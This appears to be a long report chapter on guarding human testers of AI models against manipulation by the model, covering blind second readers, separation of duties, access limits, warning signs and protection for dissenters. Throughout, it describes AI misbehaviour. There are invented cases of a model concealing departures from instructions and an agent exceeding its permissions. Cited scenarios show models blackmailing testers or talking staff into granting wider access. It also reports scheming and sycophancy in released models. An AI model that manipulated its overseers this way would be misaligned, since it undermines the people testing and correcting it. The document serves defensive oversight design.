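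Access to mental health support seems to depend heavily on employment status. Everyone who answered the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but more than three-quarters of them were full-time employees. One interviewee said that the wellbeing sessions at work were "not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues describe a contract moderator who asked full-time colleagues to help pay for a psychiatric appointment because her health insurance was inadequate. Pay also affects what support people can arrange for themselves. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, nearly 80% earned $30,000 a year or less, while more than half of the American moderators earned at least $90,000.

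Some moderators and AI contractors have gone to court over the harm:

| Case | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, California | Moderators developed PTSD and other conditions from their work | Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million and improve support |
| YouTube, California | The company failed to protect moderators, including by letting them exceed its four-hour limit | YouTube agreed in 2022 to pay $4.3 million |
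| Facebook contractor, Spain | A moderator's psychological condition was a work injury | A court in Barcelona agreed in a ruling reported in January 2024 |
| Meta and its contractors, Kenya | More than 180 former moderators alleged unfair dismissal and poor working conditions | An appeal court ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial in Kenya |
| Scale AI, California | Contractors said that writing and reviewing disturbing prompts for AI systems had traumatised them | They sued in January 2025, and the company said that it offered warnings, opt-outs and wellness programmes |

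The Scale AI case is the closest to red-teaming because the contractors said they had to write disturbing material as well as read it. Their complaint contains only allegations. The American settlements don't prove that the work caused each person's illness either, but they show that a company can end up paying for harm to people it never directly employed.

A lab that hires testers through a vendor can use the contract to require the vendor to offer the same counselling that the lab's employees get, pay testers for time spent in counselling, and let them opt out without losing work. The counselling should also continue for some months after the contract ends, since symptoms can appear late and testers may have lost their health insurance by then.

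## Keeping the tester apart from the decision

Counselling can help a tester recover from a bad month, but it doesn't correct a verdict that the model has already influenced. A lab can limit the harm by having testers supply evidence while someone who hasn't talked with the model decides whether to release it, train it further or give more people access. This is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both produce a finding and act on it.

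When someone else makes the release decision, a model that wins over its tester gains only a person who will speak in its favour. The readers and the decision-maker see only text written for someone else, so the model can't flatter their ideas, learn what impresses them or answer their doubts. Lemoine's change of mind did not alter what Google did with LaMDA because the decision wasn't his.

The protection disappears if the decision-maker reads only the tester's summary, because all the evidence has then passed through one person, who may have left out the same things the model did. It also disappears if the decision-maker asks the tested model to explain the transcripts, since the model then talks privately with the person the lab meant to keep away from it. A related model is not a safe substitute, because model judges are sometimes lenient toward behaviour typical of their own model family.

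### From test plan to decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone talks to the model, the lab writes down what counts as a failure, how many failures would block the release, and who will decide.
2. During the test, the tester keeps observations apart from interpretation, as in a handover note.
3. Two second readers score the transcripts separately, without knowing the tester's verdict or each other's.
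4. The test lead lists every disagreement and the reason for it, and keeps the original scores.
5. The decision-maker receives all the verdicts, the list of disagreements and the full transcripts.

The first step matters because a model can shift a tester's standards as well as their reading of the evidence. After three weeks, a tester may sincerely believe that the definition of deception was too strict. If the tester is right, the lab can change the definition for the next test, but it should judge this one by the old definition. Fixed criteria can miss a failure that nobody expected, so a sensible rule is to let unplanned findings delay a release without letting arguments that arise during testing excuse a failure.

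A saved transcript does not replace notes. In *A Team Approach to Crisis Negotiation*, Nelson (2009) describes a twelve-hour hostage incident he negotiated in Jonesboro, Arkansas. Five hours in, he asked a detective to keep the log. The detective stopped writing because the police were recording the calls anyway. Two hours later, Nelson needed to know when he had last spoken to the hostage and could not find this in the notes. Testers should likewise log the purpose of each unusual question during the session, because they cannot find it later by searching a long transcript.

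To keep the second readers blind, someone other than the tester should remove names, notes and scores from the transcripts, and could mix in conversations with other models so that the readers don't know which release is at stake. The tester's messages may still reveal an opinion, so after scoring, the lab can ask the readers to guess the tester's verdict. If they usually guess correctly, they may not have been blind.

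An executive is unlikely to read forty long transcripts in full, so the second readers should choose the excerpts, add a few at random, and mark where each one appears in the complete record.

### When the tester and the readers disagree

Suppose a lab wants to know whether an AI research assistant hides departures from its instructions. It plans 40 conversations and counts a concealment when the model departs from an instruction and leaves this out of its final report, even if it admits the departure later. Three or more concealments will block wider access. The tester and two readers agree that 35 conversations contain none, and they score the other five as follows.

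| Conversation | What happened | Tester | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Skipped a required check and never mentioned it | Concealed | Concealed | Concealed |
| 9 | Used last year's data, then admitted it when asked | Honest | Concealed | Concealed |
| 17 | Left out three failed runs, then admitted it when asked | Honest | Concealed | Concealed |
| 26 | Ignored a limit on the number of searches | Honest | Honest | Concealed |
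| 31 | Stopped reading halfway through a file, then admitted it when asked | Honest | Concealed | Concealed |
| Total | | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The tester's count would allow wider access, but either reader's count would block it. Averaging the three totals would hide why they differ. In conversations 9, 17 and 31, the tester gave the model credit for admitting what it had done, which the definition does not allow. The lab can correct the score without knowing whether the model charmed the tester or the tester simply values candour under questioning.

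In conversation 26, by contrast, the tester explains that a settings file had lifted the search limit before the conversation began, and the test lead finds the file. Reader B was wrong because the transcript did not include the file. The corrected total is four, so the lab withholds wider access. The decision-maker also learns that the model usually admits a departure when someone asks about it, which may help the engineers fix the problem.

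The tester and Reader A agreed on 37 of the 40 conversations, or 92.5%. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the second reading was unnecessary.

### Blind assessors in clinical trials

Some clinical trials have two people judge the same result, one who knows which treatment the patient received and one who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, odds ratios from assessors who knew the treatment were 36% more favourable to the experimental treatment than those from blinded assessors. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4% to 57%, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

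In the typical trial with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients. Reclassifying about 3% of patients was typically enough to remove the bias. As in the invented example, a few judgements biased in the same direction can change a result even when overall agreement is high.

Evidence from other outcomes points the same way, but comparisons between separate trials often do not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports exaggerated effects for subjective rating scales and for the time until an event, but a negligible difference in analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded with unblinded trials of similar treatments. In 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, it found no average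 difference between trials with and without blinded assessors (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference).

Testers mostly look for harm, so the results on drug safety are especially relevant. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* analysed 858 trials and also found no difference, with a ratio of 1.00.

Comparing separate trials is a weaker method, because unblinded trials may differ from blinded ones in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend that trials keep using blinding. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies. They pooled three that compared assessors within the same trials and found, with moderate confidence, a bias of 14%. That estimate seems a safer guide than 36%, though it is still uncertain.

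The bias in these trials came from what assessors knew or hoped, and no patient was trying to get a lenient score. The trials don't show that weeks of conversation would produce a larger bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial, although a sample of 21 trials could easily be too small to detect one. Blind reading is still worthwhile for an important test, since it takes only a few hours per long transcript.

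A lab should also record how it kept its readers blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, but five did not explain how they maintained it.

### Who assigns, pays and rechecks the auditor

Blind reading does little if everyone involved depends on keeping the same client satisfied. In Gujarat, India, polluting factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old system.

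| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price averaging about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who rechecked | Nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random 20% of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus pay in the second year |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% did. A thorough audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants in the new one. The plants then cut their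 pollution, and the state adopted the reforms in 2015.

Under the old system, an audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. These safeguards achieved little while the plant still chose the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most, but they do give some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

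For a lab, the equivalent is to have someone outside the model's development team assign the testers, pay them the same whatever they find, and choose which transcripts to recheck. Paying for accuracy is harder because a judgement about a model's character, unlike a pollution reading, may have no true value to check it against. The lab could pay a bonus for correctly scoring transcripts with planted failures.

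A 20% recheck would also do less in a lab than it did in Gujarat. In the invented example, a random recheck of eight of the 40 conversations would find at least one of the tester's three errors only about half the time. The prospect of a check changed the Gujarat auditors' behaviour because they could avoid being caught by reporting honestly, but a tester swayed by a model already believes they are being honest. Random checks may suit routine tests, but second readers should score every transcript that could decide a release.

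### Negotiators and handlers

Police forces separate negotiating from decision-making, partly because negotiating can impair judgement. Nelson quotes a rule from Dominick Misino, a former New York negotiator who trains others: "Commanders do not negotiate and negotiators do not command." He explains that the negotiator is directly involved in the conflict and can lose perspective. The negotiator must also consult the commander before making any promise or trade, which gains time.

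Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Crisis Negotiations Teams* policy, negotiators choose their own technique, subject to the incident commander's review, but make no decisions about hostages, suspects, deployment or tactics. An older British job profile, the College of Policing's *Hostage and Crisis Negotiator*, similarly has negotiators work to the commander's strategy. A tester can likewise choose the next question while having no say over the model's release.

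*Negotiation Position Papers* recommends that negotiators advise the commander in a written paper that separates the current situation, the team's assessment and its recommendations. The assessment covers the negotiator's rapport with the subject. Testers' reports could also describe their rapport with the model, since a decision-maker should know if the tester has grown fond of it.

The rule comes from experience, and no trial seems to have compared negotiators who command with those who don't. Commanders in a siege have only minutes or hours to decide, while a lab can usually take several days, so a lab has less excuse for relying on a spoken summary.

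Running an informant is closer to weeks of testing, because an officer must maintain a relationship with someone who may be lying. British public authorities do this under the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), and Scotland has a parallel code. Both distinguish a handler, who deals with the source from day to day, from a controller, who supervises the handler and oversees how the authority uses the source. A third person, the authorising officer, approves the operation. The Scottish Government's *Covert human intelligence sources* makes the handler responsible for directing the source, recording information and monitoring the source's security and welfare. The handler usually ranks below the authorising officer.

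Under Buckinghamshire Council's *Covert Surveillance Policy and Procedure*, the handler tells the controller about anything in the source's circumstances that could affect the source's conduct, the source's safety or the risk assessment. Where appropriate, the authorising officer then considers whether the operation should continue. In a lab, the tester would take the handler's role, the test lead the controller's, and the release decision-maker the authorising officer's.

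A controller who benefits from not asking questions adds little protection. Mark Kennedy, the undercover officer described earlier, had supervisors throughout his deployment. In 2021 a British tribunal concluded that senior officers had either been extraordinarily naive and unquestioning or turned a blind eye to conduct that was useful to the operation.

### How AI companies divide the work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all separate testing from the final decision in their published safety frameworks. They revise these documents often, so versions newer than those dated below may assign some duties differently.

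Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's safety leaders. The group recommends safeguards for the model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received a written report on the model's capabilities and made the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

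These arrangements separate the roles but mostly don't specify what evidence executives must see. None of the three versions requires second readers who don't know the tester's verdict, or requires transcripts to accompany the report, so an executive could follow any of them and still see only a summary.

They also don't give manipulation of staff as a reason for the division. Google DeepMind's framework has since come closest to the subject. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large enough scale to cause severe harm. That threshold concerns the public, and a model that sways its own evaluators is a different problem. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a company should explicitly address this different problem in its safety case, the structured argument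 that a particular use of a model carries acceptable risk. Among other measures, they propose controlling how information passes between the model and employees.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but the company usually decides what they can see. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 says that outside groups designed their own tests but had only black-box access, meaning they could send the model requests and read its replies but not inspect its workings. METR saw some of GPT-5's reasoning for its August 2025 evaluation, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published report. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, promises outside reviewers more. In some circumstances, they will see the company's risk report with few or no redactions and publish their own review.

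An evaluator who needs the company's permission for the next test has some of the Gujarat auditors' problem, even if the company doesn't pay them. Publishing the evaluator's advice can help. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version, which Anthropic's own tests suggested was better. Readers could see that the evaluator and the company had reached different conclusions about different versions, and could ask whether the later tests were good enough.

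### What the division costs

Transcripts don't record everything a tester learns. The tester knows which questions were traps, which attacks they abandoned before typing them, and what was in the settings file in conversation 26. An experienced tester may also sense well in advance that a model is close to failing. If the lab counts only what a blind reader can confirm, it may discard its best early warnings.

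A decision-maker who took no part in the testing can also ignore a tester's warning more easily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. Before the release, some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good, although none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company later called this the wrong decision.

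The strongest objection to this separation may be commercial pressure. A decision-maker with a launch date has an incentive to approve the model even if it manipulates no one. The Gujarat audits show how badly such an incentive can distort a report, but nobody has measured how much a model can distort a tester's report. Moving the decision from a tester who may be slightly too fond of the model to an executive who needs the revenue could make the outcome worse.

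Two rights for testers would reduce these problems. First, a tester could record a dissent that nobody else may edit and that the decision-maker must answer in writing before the release. Second, the tester and the decision-maker could each ask to speak to the other without a manager in between.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why the second right matters. Engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in very cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers had objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

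If the decision-maker questions the tester directly, the model can still influence the decision through the tester, because a sincere tester may argue the model's case better than the model could. The decision-maker should therefore read the second readers' findings and write down a provisional decision before meeting the tester. Questions about particular events, such as why the tester abandoned a line of attack at message 80, are safer than asking whether the model seems trustworthy. If the decision changes after the meeting, the decision-maker should record which new fact changed it.

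A company can still record a dissent and release the model anyway, and testers won't use either right if they expect retaliation. Neither right changes what the decision-maker stands to gain. The company can stop tying that person's bonus to the launch date and let an outside evaluator publish without its approval, but it still decides whether to sell its own product.

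## Restricting access and responding to a tester who may have been manipulated

A tester with no say over a model's release may still be able to connect the model to the internet, copy its weights or switch off a monitor. Companies call this insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access will harm the organisation. The CERT insider-threat guide, from Carnegie Mellon University, includes people who do harm unintentionally as well as those who intend it.

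Many insider-threat controls suit testers because they work regardless of a person's motive. A rule that requires a second person's approval to copy a model's weights stops both a thief and a tester who sincerely believes the model deserves its freedom. The rule also applies to everyone in the same job, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect. Other insider-threat practices work less well for testers. The threat of prosecution may not deter people who think they are doing right, and checking for debts or grudges won't identify a tester who has grown fond of a model.

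### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means giving people only the access their tasks require. It is one of the safeguards in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. Most testers need to send messages, read replies and write notes, but not to change the model's tools, edit the logs or open the files that hold its weights. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

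Testers who are also engineers with wide access should hold test conversations from a separate account without that access, much as NIST calls for administrators to use ordinary accounts for routine work. If a test requires the model to have something valuable, such as a mailbox, the lab can supply a fake one.

Two people should approve any step that gives a model more freedom, such as connecting it to the internet, removing a filter or exporting its files. The second person shouldn't be a tester who took part in the same conversations, because the model could have persuaded both. But anyone should be able to pause a model without approval, since waiting would prolong the danger.

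Logs let the lab find and reverse a harmful action, though they don't prevent it. NIST recommends recording every use of special privileges, because authorised people can misuse them "either intentionally or unintentionally". It also recommends separating the staff who grant access from those who audit it. A lab should store the logs where neither the tester nor the model can change them. It should also tell testers what it records, and it should never log their counselling.

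People tend to accumulate old permissions as they change jobs. NIST tells organisations to review access at every transfer but lets them set the deadline. The version for cloud services used by the US government sets it at 24 hours, according to Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*. A lab could apply the same deadline whenever a tester moves to another model. The lab also needs vendors and outside evaluators to report departures, or a contractor may keep a working login for months after leaving.

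### Testers who hold no other access

The plan for a designated staff, described earlier, takes its headings from NIST's personnel controls and makes several of those controls stricter. Its testers could not write code for the company's systems or change anyone's permissions. They could never transfer to another post, least of all one involving model weights or the company's long-term direction. NIST suggests exit interviews that remind departing staff of their confidentiality agreements. Under the plan, interviewers would also ask how favourably they view AI and whether they are loyal to humanity. The plan would exclude outside testers, including independent evaluators and most specialists.

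The first restriction gives strong protection because a tester without other access has little to hand over, however devoted they become. Its drawbacks are modest, and the main one is delay, because the tester has to ask an engineer to change a setting.

The ban on transfers addresses a slower danger, such as a model winning over a tester who becomes head of security six months later. The influence would have to last that long without anyone noticing. This is possible, since in one trial mentioned earlier, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo still affected people's belief in conspiracy theories two months later. But nobody has shown that a model can create lasting loyalty to itself in a professional tester.

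The drawbacks of the ban are much clearer. Ambitious testers would have to leave the company to advance, and good candidates would see this before applying. The person who best understands how a model evades questions could not join the team trying to fix it. The ban also would not stop a former tester from taking a job with access to model weights at a competitor, where nobody knows what happened in the tester's conversations with the model.

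A waiting period would keep much of the protection. Testers could move immediately to designing tests or writing automated ones. Before taking a job that involves model weights or release decisions, they might wait six months while an independent reviewer reads a sample of their last transcripts. Six months is a guess, and a lab should shorten it if reviewers find no signs of manipulation.

The plan also lets other staff talk to a new model only after the testers have finished their checks, and only if nobody has modified the model since. This is sensible for first contact, but every update would restart the restriction. Once the whole company uses the model, it could also influence people other than the testers.

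### What fraud figures say about mandatory leave

Banks make staff take leave partly because many frauds need constant upkeep. An employee who hides a theft by altering records every few days can't easily do so while away, and a stand-in may notice the discrepancy. American regulators recommend that people in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. A manipulated tester has no such scheme to maintain, but a stand-in could still notice that the tester had stopped asking certain questions. Leave also interrupts contact with the model, provided the tester doesn't talk to it while away.

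The usual evidence for mandatory leave comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. It counts job rotation and mandatory leave as one control, which 27% of the organisations had.

| | With rotation or mandatory leave | Without |
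|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time to detection | 8 months | 12 months |

The median loss was 49% lower with the control, but this doesn't show that the control halves losses. 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had it, compared with 32% of larger ones. The larger organisations were also more likely to have an internal audit department (92% against 38%) and a reporting hotline (85% against 24%). The difference in losses could come from any of these, or from better management in general.

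All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, including some that have little to do with catching thieves. Organisations with employee support programmes, for example, lost 36% less. Such programmes may prevent some thefts by people in financial trouble, but a more likely explanation is that employers who offer them also do many other things well.

Losses can also influence controls. According to ACFE, organisations that changed their controls after a fraud had a median loss of $120,000, compared with $50,000 for those that changed nothing. The larger losses more likely prompted the changes than resulted from them.

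The survey also includes only discovered frauds, so a control can lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose three known frauds cost $50,000, $130,000 and $400,000, for a median of $130,000. If mandatory leave exposes two more frauds of $20,000 each, the median falls to $50,000, although the total known loss has risen. Finding the small frauds is useful, but the lower median exaggerates the benefit.

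Mandatory leave is still worth adopting in a lab, because testers need holidays anyway and arranging a stand-in requires little more than a planned handover. The fraud figures are weak support for it, and they don't measure how much leave would reduce a model's influence on a tester.

### Signs that call for a check

Five signs give a lab reason to look more closely at a tester's work. Each also has innocent explanations.

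| Sign | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to exceed time or access limits | An attack is close to working, or the test plan allowed too little time | Ask what the extra time would test, and whether a colleague could do it |
| Unlogged contact with the model | The logging software failed, or the tester was using the public version to plan a holiday | Ask the tester, then look for a technical fault |
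| Secrecy about sessions | The material is embarrassing, or the tester is trying not to influence a second reader | Let the tester talk to someone outside the team |
| Advocacy for wider access for the model | The test really is unrealistic without it | Ask whether a safer arrangement would serve the same purpose |
| Verdicts that diverge from second readers' | The tester knows something the transcript omits, or the definition is unclear | List the disagreements and the reason for each |

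A tester may also be secretive out of fear. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a model could gain a person's trust over many conversations, learn something compromising and then use it to blackmail them. A tester in that position needs help quickly, but is unlikely to ask for it if the lab treats secrecy as misconduct.

Requests for wider access can be hard to judge because each may have a plausible reason. In another scenario from Dassanayake and colleagues, a model does useful safety research, then presents broader access as a way to speed up that research. Researchers eventually let it examine its own weights, supposedly to find vulnerabilities, and come to believe they are advancing safety. The lab should therefore consider the series of requests as well as the latest one.

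Most testers who show a warning sign probably haven't been manipulated. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but it has no matching figure for honest employees. In ACFE's figures, refusing to take holidays is among the signs associated with the highest median losses, at $250,000, but many honest people avoid holidays too.

Suppose a model has manipulated 10 of a lab's 200 testers. Eight of the 10 show a warning sign of manipulation, but so do 57 (30%) of the other 190. Only eight of the 65 testers with a sign, about one in eight, have therefore been manipulated, so a sign is a good reason to ask a tester questions but not to accuse them. Several signs together are stronger evidence, unless one cause, such as a deadline, explains them all.

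### How to respond

If the first check doesn't explain the sign, the lab can respond in five steps:

1. **Pause live contact without penalty.** The tester keeps full pay, including any hours a contractor would have worked, and stops talking to the model and its close relatives. Someone else saves the logs. The tester writes down what they think of the model and why, before hearing anyone else's opinion.
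2. **Get an independent reading of the transcripts.** The readers should not know the tester's verdicts or why the lab has asked for the reading. They start with the earliest sessions, so that they can see whether the tester's standards changed.
3. **Offer confidential support.** The offer should come on the day of the pause, from a counsellor who has no part in the investigation.
4. **Retest the affected findings.** A new tester or a script repeats the doubtful parts, including findings that made the model look bad. Everything after the first doubtful exchange needs checking, even if the tester's later work looks careful.
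5. **Decide on return.** The tester sees the evidence and can answer it. They may go back to the same model, test a different one or do other work for a while, and the lab records its reasons.

The pause should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because an open-ended pause is effectively a suspension. The person who orders it should not be responsible for launching the model.

In an invented case, Dana is three weeks into testing whether a coding agent stays within its permissions. The lab will give the agent wider access only if it oversteps in no more than 5% of runs. In one week, Dana twice asks for extra hours and proposes connecting the agent to the company's real code, because the test server seems too artificial. One of her logged messages refers to a conversation the night before, but the record contains no such session. Two other readers conclude that the agent overstepped in four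 of the latest 12 conversations, while Dana counted only one.

The test lead pauses Dana's sessions that afternoon. Dana explains that she used her personal account to ask the agent about a permission rule, and hands over the chat. Two new readers review all 30 of her conversations and agree with her judgments on the first 18. In the 19th, the agent argued that a rule about shared folders was ambiguous, and Dana stopped counting breaches of it.

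The readers also think the rule is ambiguous, so engineers replay the openings of the last 12 conversations, five times each with the old wording and five times with a clearer rule. The agent oversteps in 24 of 60 runs with the old wording and 9 of 60 with the new. Dana was right that the wording caused many of the breaches. But the agent still oversteps in 15% of runs, three times the limit, so it doesn't get wider access. An engineer makes the test server more realistic instead of connecting the real code.

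The report credits Dana with finding the ambiguous rule. After ten days, she starts testing another model. The lab never establishes whether the agent manipulated her, and it doesn't need to, because it has corrected the finding and Dana hasn't lost pay or standing.

### When the tester may be right

Dana's case was easy to assess because anyone could read the rule and rerun the test. A tester's change of mind is harder to assess when it rests on something nobody else can examine. The lab can ask whether a colleague who has never talked to the model could reach the same conclusion from the evidence. Such a colleague could check the claim that "the rule has two meanings", but not the claim that "you would understand if you had spent three weeks with it".

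An argument is no less valid because the model made it first, and a lab that rejected every idea from a model would lose some of its best findings. But evidence that others can check may still be one-sided, so the checker also has to look for examples that neither the model nor the tester chose.

A tester's conviction can be correct even when it depends on having been in the conversation. The expert testers who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly had little more than a feeling, and OpenAI was wrong to overrule them. A lab should treat such a feeling as a reason to design a new test. It can also require less evidence when the feeling supports caution, because delaying a release for a week over a mistaken hunch usually does little harm, while removing a safeguard over one may be impossible to undo.

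Claims about a model's welfare are the most difficult case. If a tester concludes that a model suffers, others can check some of the evidence, such as whether the model still reports distress when someone rephrases the question, or whether it avoids certain tasks when it has a free choice. LaMDA's account of itself changed with the way people addressed it, which made it weak evidence. But consistent answers would not prove that a model has experiences, since it could have learned to give them from human writing.

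A tester's strong sense that a model is conscious is little evidence that it is, because a model could produce that impression whether or not it was conscious. A sceptic's confidence that the model isn't conscious may be just as hard to support. The lab therefore shouldn't require testers to prove that a model is conscious before taking their concern seriously, or treat the concern as a symptom.

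A lab can decide how to respond without settling whether the model has moral status. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a model persuading an employee that it has moral status and that this status requires freedoms incompatible with its safety restrictions. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a being that suffers can also be dangerous. The lab could drop needlessly cruel prompts, or let the model end abusive conversations, as Anthropic has done with some Claude models. These steps do little harm if the tester is wrong. Before giving the model internet access or turning off its monitors, the lab would need separate evidence that doing so is safe.

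### How a lab could dismiss dissent as manipulation

The same procedure could silence a tester who is right. Once a manager suggests that a model has manipulated someone, almost anything that person does can seem to confirm it. The manager can read calm disagreement as a sign of deep influence and anger as a sign of attachment. Even the tester's expertise can seem suspect, because they acquired it by talking to the model. The exit interviews in the plan for a designated staff would make this worse, since a company could record an unwelcome opinion about AI as a sign of disloyalty.

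A company saves money when a tester overlooks a serious fault, so it has more incentive to question a report of one than a lenient verdict. A model that sought more freedom would usually benefit from a lenient verdict too, so manipulation is a less likely explanation for a report that delays a launch. It is still possible, because a sycophantic model can confirm a tester's suspicions as readily as their hopes.

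Several rules make this abuse harder:

- The lab fixes the signs in advance and bases them on conduct or disagreement with second readers, never on an opinion alone.
- It applies them equally to lenient and harsh verdicts.
- A paused tester's dissent still goes to the decision-maker, unedited, along with the independent reading.
- Someone outside the company can see how many testers the lab has paused and what each had reported.

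Suppose second readers overrule as many lenient verdicts as harsh ones in a year, but nine of the ten testers the lab pauses had reported serious faults. Manipulation would then be a poor explanation for which testers the lab paused.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge motives, although neither side has suggested that a model manipulated anyone. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive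 information".

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reported that the researchers also feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

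These public statements don't establish which account is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and also enforce it more strictly against critics. An accusation of manipulation would be even harder to assess, because it concerns the tester's state of mind and there may be no document to check.

### Protected ways to report a concern

Testers need a way to raise concerns without going through the people they are worried about. Inside the company, this could be a named person who reports to the board and has no role in launching products. An anonymous channel also helps, though a tester on a team of three may be easy to identify. Neither the tested model nor a related one should sort or summarise the reports.

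Fraud investigations suggest how much such reports can matter. In ACFE's survey, tips exposed 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. People who used a formal channel chose web forms (46%) and email (34%) more often than the telephone (23%). Tips may reveal less in a lab, because a distorted test is harder to recognise than a theft.

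A tester also needs a way to report concerns outside the company, to a regulator or an independent evaluator, and the confidentiality agreement should specify clearly what they may disclose there. Legal protection for such reports varies. British law can protect workers who turn out to be mistaken, provided their belief was reasonable, which matters for a tester whom a model may have misled. A California law passed in 2025 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

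Contractors and volunteers may have less protection, and a company can punish them without firing anyone. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often reward outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models rather than money. An expert who reports an inconvenient fault may not hear from the company again. A lab can reduce this risk by agreeing on a series of tests in advance, so that one unwelcome report doesn't end the expert's work.

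A pause can also cut testers off from the transcripts just when they need them as evidence. When the pause starts, the lab should give a complete copy to someone independent, who can let the tester consult it. Testers can then defend their conclusions without taking confidential files home, which could give the lab a separate reason to fire them.

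## A worked plan for a 30-day test, and how to check that it works

Suppose a lab has 30 days to test an unreleased model, and its plan needs 400 hours of live conversation. The 30-day figure comes from an American executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the US government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

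Developers and the government would choose together which trusted partners get early access. The order does not guarantee that outside evaluators will be included, so an evaluator left out would need its own agreement with the developer. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

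Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, but that includes time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. A lab that wants four weeks of conversation therefore has to design its tests and prepare its testers before the 30 days begin.

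### How many people the plan needs

The plan limits each tester to two live hours a day, three days a week, for a total of 24 hours over four weeks. These caps are cautious assumptions, and no study shows that they are the right ones.

| Arrangement | Live person-hours | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests alone | 400 | 17 |
| Two people share a quarter of the conversation hours | 500 | 21 |
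| Two people share every hour | 800 | 34 |

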